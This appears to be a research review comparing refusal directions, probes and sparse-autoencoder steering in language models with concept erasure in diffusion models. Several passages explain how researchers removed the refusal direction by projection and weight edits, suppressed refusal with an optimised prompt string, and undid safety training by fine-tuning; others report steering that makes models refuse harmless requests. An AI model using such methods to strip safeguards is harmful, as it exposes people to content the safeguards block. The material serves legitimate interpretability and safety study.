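Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a direction behind this behaviour in 13 open models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They calculated a difference of means from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions at every layer, for each token between the instruction and the reply. They then kept the vector r that worked best on separate examples.

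Adding r at one layer made the models refuse harmless requests. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous". To remove the direction, the team subtracted each activation's component along it, at every layer and token:

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) · r̂

Here r̂ is r scaled to length 1. If r̂ is (0.6, 0.8) and x is (5, 0), their dot product is 3, so x′ is (5, 0) − 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, −2.4). The dot product of x′ with r̂ is zero. The team made the same change permanent by editing the weights, then tested the edited models on 159 harmful requests.

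The table compares these results with those of Konovalova and colleagues, who subtracted averaged directions for nudity in FLUX.1 schnell. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Intervention | Effect on the target | Effect on other abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the refusal direction | Harmful requests answered rose from 7% to 79% in Qwen 7B and from 9% to 78% in Qwen 72B | MMLU changed by at most 1.4 points in the largest model of each family |
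| Subtracting nudity directions | Exposed body parts fell from 612 to 105 | FID rose from 31.6 to 31.9 |

Averaged directions can therefore be strong and fairly precise in both kinds of model. But the result for refusal depended on the model. Llama-2 7B answered 80% of the harmful requests without its standard safety instructions, but only 23% with them. Scores on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest models. Arditi and colleagues suggest that this happened because some of the questions, such as those about conspiracies and stereotypes, are close to topics the models refuse. FID could easily miss a similar loss in pictures of things that resemble the target, such as swimwear.

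### Diffusion models have no refusal to strengthen

The two interventions in the table had opposite purposes. Arditi and colleagues switched off a safeguard, while Konovalova and colleagues tried to create one.

Chat models are trained on many examples of refusals, and a developer can make them refuse more often without removing any knowledge. Most diffusion models cannot refuse and always return a picture. To block nudity inside the network, an engineer has to suppress the concept itself and rely on the network to draw something sensible in its place. SAE steering often fails to produce a sensible replacement, leaving visible artifacts in about half of the images. SalUn trains the model to draw a chosen replacement, which is the closest equivalent to teaching it a refusal, and it did little damage to other objects.

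A learned refusal is easy to remove once the weights are public. Arditi and colleagues disabled it in a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $5 of computing, without using any examples of harmful answers. A prompt can also suppress it. When they added a string of characters to harmful instructions in Qwen 1.8B, important attention heads attended less to the instruction, and the activations looked much like those for harmless requests. They tested only one such string on one model.

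UCE and ESD-x have a similar weakness in diffusion models, because optimised inputs often bring the erased concept back.

### One switch or many

Later work found that refusal is more complicated than a single direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in several languages, describes two results from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness, which they read at the instruction, and for refusal, which they read just after it. *Minionese* explains that a jailbreak can stop a model from refusing while the model's activations still represent the request as harmful.

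This separation is useful for detection because a monitor that detects harmfulness in the model's activations might catch a request that the model fails to refuse. CSTI is a comparable detector for images, based on how a prompt changes a diffusion model's activations, but diffusion models have no counterpart to the refusal direction.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal, including refusals of requests that broke safety rules, exceeded the model's abilities or were too vague. Each category had its own direction, but steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing more harmful requests and refusing more harmless ones. SAE features suggested that this was because the categories shared a core set of refusal features, while other features mainly changed the style of the refusal.

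A developer of a language model can therefore use one behaviour, refusal, to cover many harms. With images, Konovalova and colleagues needed separate directions for each category of harm, so if an engineer forgets a category, there is no general refusal to block those images.

### Detecting a concept

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested SAEs against simpler methods on two Gemma 2 models, using 500 concepts and two layers per model. The supervised methods had 144 examples for each concept, half with the concept and half without. The table shows the average results.

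| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The detection score is the chance that a random passage with the concept scores higher than a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Choosing SAE features with labelled examples closed most of the gap, which suggests that the automatic descriptions caused much of it. But a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, so these concepts were often easy to recognise from the vocabulary.

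D-Scope's single feature for nudity scored 0.98 on the same measure. This doesn't show that SAEs detect concepts better in diffusion models than in language models, because the researchers used labelled images to choose that feature for one highly visible concept, while AxBench averaged over 500 concepts of many kinds. A fair test would compare the nudity feature with a linear probe on the same images.

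In language models, probes have usually done as well as SAEs or better. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in prompts unlike those used for training. SAEs did worse than linear probes, which the team found very effective and needed little compute. Partly for this reason, the team gave basic SAE research a lower priority. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that SAEs sometimes beat simpler methods on individual datasets, but adding SAEs to a set of those methods did not consistently improve results. SAEs also seemed promising for finding spurious correlations and poor-quality data, but simpler methods gave similar results.

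An engineer who already knows which concept to detect should therefore start with a linear probe. An SAE may still help find concepts that nobody has labelled.

### Probes as monitors

Probes are attractive as monitors because they read activations that the model already computes. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, describe an earlier probe by McKenzie and colleagues that detects high-stakes conversations, such as requests for investment advice. It rivalled language models fine-tuned as monitors while using up to a million times less computation. This was a research test, so it doesn't show how many false alarms the probe would raise in a public service.

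Developers have also applied simple directions to commercial models. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic's research on whether Claude Sonnet recognises that it is being tested, in which simple activation steering worked better than more complex methods. The interpretability team that Nanda leads at Google DeepMind now prefers projects that it can check against a measurable task on current models.

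Bajwa and Poesio also tested whether a direction that detects a behaviour well can also steer the model towards it. They compared differences of means with logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, on Llama 3.1 8B. For deception and high-stakes situations, logistic regression detected better and differences of means steered better. For sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's false claim, the pattern reversed, partly because of the data. The best layer for steering could come well before the best layer for detection.

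AxBench found an even wider gap between detection and steering for linear probes, which were among the best at detecting concepts and the worst at steering. Cassano and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about SAE features in diffusion models, so the gap occurs in both language and image models. Engineers should choose the layer and direction separately for detection and steering.

### Steering against simple baselines

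For the steering scores in the table, a language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The total is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a combined score of 1.5. A zero on any of the three makes the combined score zero, so a method can't score well by adding the concept to nonsense.

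Prompting won easily, which isn't surprising because developers train language models to follow instructions. Its closest counterpart for blocking harmful images is probably Safe Latent Diffusion, which guides the picture away from a written list of unsafe concepts. Whether it beats SAeUron depends on the harm. Cassano and colleagues list a count of 18 exposed body parts for SAeUron and 212 for the medium setting of Safe Latent Diffusion. On the other I2P categories, SAeUron barely helped, and Safe Latent Diffusion did much better.

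SAE steering has beaten a text-based baseline in diffusion models, but only for a concept that a detector can clearly identify. Even in that case, damaged images may account for some of the advantage.

AxBench measured how well a method adds a concept, whereas a safety intervention has to remove one. Removing is harder, as Surkov and colleagues found when deleted objects reappeared elsewhere in the picture. AxBench scores may therefore overstate how well a method would block harmful images.

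### What stronger refusal costs

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAE steering for safety. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. They asked the model how to make a Molotov cocktail and recorded which features activated on at least two tokens of its refusal, which left fewer than 100 candidates. They then found the feature that increased refusals most consistently and fixed it at a high value throughout each answer.

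GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Method | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 58% | 6% | 69% | 83% |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 70% | 18% | 68% | 84% |
| Feature fixed at 10 | 91% | 41% | 59% | 70% |
| Feature fixed at 12 | 96% | 68% | 36% | 36% |

At the higher setting, the model refused nearly every harmful prompt, but also two thirds of the harmless ones, and it lost more than half of its accuracy in mathematics. The team found no refusals among the test answers, so refusals didn't cause that loss. On MMLU, the steered model began to choose option C far more often than the others.

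Amplifying a feature unrelated to refusal, one for Western philosophy, could reduce the scores even more. With that feature amplified, the model generated the false claim that the computer scientist Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. A smaller test on Llama 3.1 8B showed the same trade-off. Refusals of harmful prompts rose from 60% to 80%, but the GSM8K score fell from 79% to 61%.

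The damage to ordinary output looks much smaller in diffusion models than in language models, as SAeUron hardly changed FID on everyday captions. One reason is that SAeUron acts only where it detects the concept, while O'Brien and colleagues kept their feature active all the time. They suggest steering only when a separate classifier flags the prompt.

Selective steering doesn't solve the whole problem. On images of objects that SAeUron was supposed to keep, Cassano and colleagues measured an FID of 50.6 with steering and 34.9 with patch replacement, so steering probably made many of those images worse too. The feature may activate on similar objects, as when removing cats also affected dogs.

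### Choosing features by their effect

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) that AxBench used many of the wrong features. They distinguish input features, which respond to something in the text, from output features, which change what the model writes next. One feature responded strongly to the word "primary", but amplifying it only made the model repeat "school". Another had no clear link to the input text, yet amplifying it made the model write sensible sentences about hair.

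To find output features, the team first uses the model's own weights to list the 20 words that each feature promotes most. They then amplify the feature once on a neutral prompt and look at the listed word that the model now ranks highest:

P = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) · probability

If that word ranks 10th out of 1,000 and has a probability of 0.05, P is 0.99 × 0.05, or about 0.05. The feature's output score is how much P increases when the feature is amplified. Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. Input features were more common in the early layers, and output features were more common in roughly the last third of the network.

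The table shows the effect on AxBench for the larger Gemma model.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as reported by AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE in the new test, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE in the new test, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but their scores were already higher than AxBench's before they filtered any features. Filtering alone improved the scores 1.9-fold at layer 20 and 1.2-fold at layer 31. AxBench took its concepts from the features' descriptions, so removing a feature probably also removed its concept from the average. If so, the filtered score covers easier concepts than the LoRA score does.

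Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, found another way to improve the features. They labelled the features using the topic tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and tuned each feature's steering strength separately. On several of the sites, SAE steering then came close to LoRA's AxBench score, though it still did worse than prompting. This also held at a layer they hadn't used to develop the method. Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference, so better labels may matter as much as a direct test of the effect. Even so, they call feature steering a form of "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for products.

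SAE steering can beat prompting on some narrow tasks. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, steered models to ask one type of question, for example about causes or alternatives. The method combines features to move the overall pattern of active features towards the pattern in example questions. On Gemma 2 9B, it beat a prompt for five of the seven question types. The comparison gives steering an advantage, because Morise reported its best result over many strengths. Stronger steering also eventually made the text less fluent.

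These results suggest that engineers working on diffusion models should improve how they choose features before giving up on SAE steering. In language models, *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested feature scores similar to SAeUron's and found that the top-scoring features weren't the best set for steering. Features whose directions resembled that of a linear probe often worked about as well as the top-scoring ones, so adding them could help when an SAE has split a concept into several parts.

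An output score would be harder to calculate for images. A language model's weights link each feature to a list of words, and one pass through the network shows whether those words become more likely. An image feature has no such list, so the engineer usually has to generate pictures and judge them. A fast model such as SDXL Turbo would be a sensible choice for trying this.

### Removing knowledge and getting it back

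Erasing a concept from a diffusion model is more like removing knowledge from a language model than making it refuse requests. There is limited evidence that SAEs can be used to remove knowledge from language models. O'Brien and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Farrell, Lau and Conmy as showing that feature steering can make a language model unlearn some of its biology knowledge.

Cassano and colleagues describe a related problem that Mayne and colleagues found in language models. Useful steering vectors often need negative amounts of some features, but an SAE's encoder can only produce zero or positive amounts. SAeUron has the same problem with images, since it needs negative multipliers to block most objects. The need for unnatural activations therefore seems to come from the method, not just from working with images.

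Changes to the weights are harder to reverse than steering, but research on language models shows that reversing them may take little work. Arditi and colleagues cite studies in which fine-tuning on harmful examples undid safety training with almost no loss of ability, and others in which even harmless training data weakened safety training. They also cite a study in which Lee and colleagues trained a model to be less toxic, then reversed the effect by rescaling a small number of weights.

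These results are about trained behaviour, so they don't show how quickly a model relearns facts that a developer has tried to remove. They are most comparable to edits that make a diffusion model avoid a concept it can still draw. SAE-Audit found signs of this kind of avoidance in more than half of its tests.

### Why images behave differently

An engineer can see where a feature acts in an image and check that it marks the right patches before replacing their activations. Text has no equally simple equivalent, because replacing the activations for a few words could change the meaning of the whole sentence.

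But this check works least well in the early denoising steps, when it matters most. Cassano and colleagues found that the marked patches were scattered in those steps and clustered around the object only later. By then the layout is largely settled, and it may be too late to remove a body or a weapon cleanly.

A diffusion model also revises every part of the picture at each step. If an engineer removes a concept at one layer, it can return from the prompt, a neighbouring patch or another layer, and there may be 50 steps in which this can happen. A language model can't change a word it has already written, although it can return to a blocked topic in the next sentence.

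The outputs also fail in different ways. A language model chooses each token from a fixed vocabulary, so a badly steered one may repeat "hair" many times or give a wrong answer, but it still writes recognisable words. An image decoder turns almost any latent into coloured pixels, including a latent halfway between two concepts. This may be why some images contain cat fur but no cat.

Small mistakes matter more in text than in images. One wrong digit spoils the answer to a mathematics problem, but a slightly wrong leaf does not spoil a picture of a tree. MMLU and GSM8K can therefore reveal damage that FID would not. Researchers could make the image tests stricter by asking steered models for harmless pictures that are easy to get wrong, such as five cups on a table or a sign with a particular sentence on it.

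Lin and colleagues also note that researchers traced the recall of facts in language models mainly to one type of component in the middle layers, whereas visual concepts are spread across the layers of the U-Net. A local edit to the U-Net is therefore more likely to leave the model with another way to produce the concept. Lin and colleagues add that researchers haven't yet worked out how to trace complete circuits, the connected sets of components that perform a task, in models that handle images.

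Differences in scoring make it hard to say which kind of model is easier to steer. An answer that includes the concept but makes no sense gets no credit on AxBench, but a grey smear can count as a successful removal on UnlearnCanvas. When Cassano and colleagues added the share of images without artifacts to the three UnlearnCanvas scores, SAeUron's average for objects fell from 82% to 72%. The harmonic mean, which AxBench uses, would lower it to about 67%.
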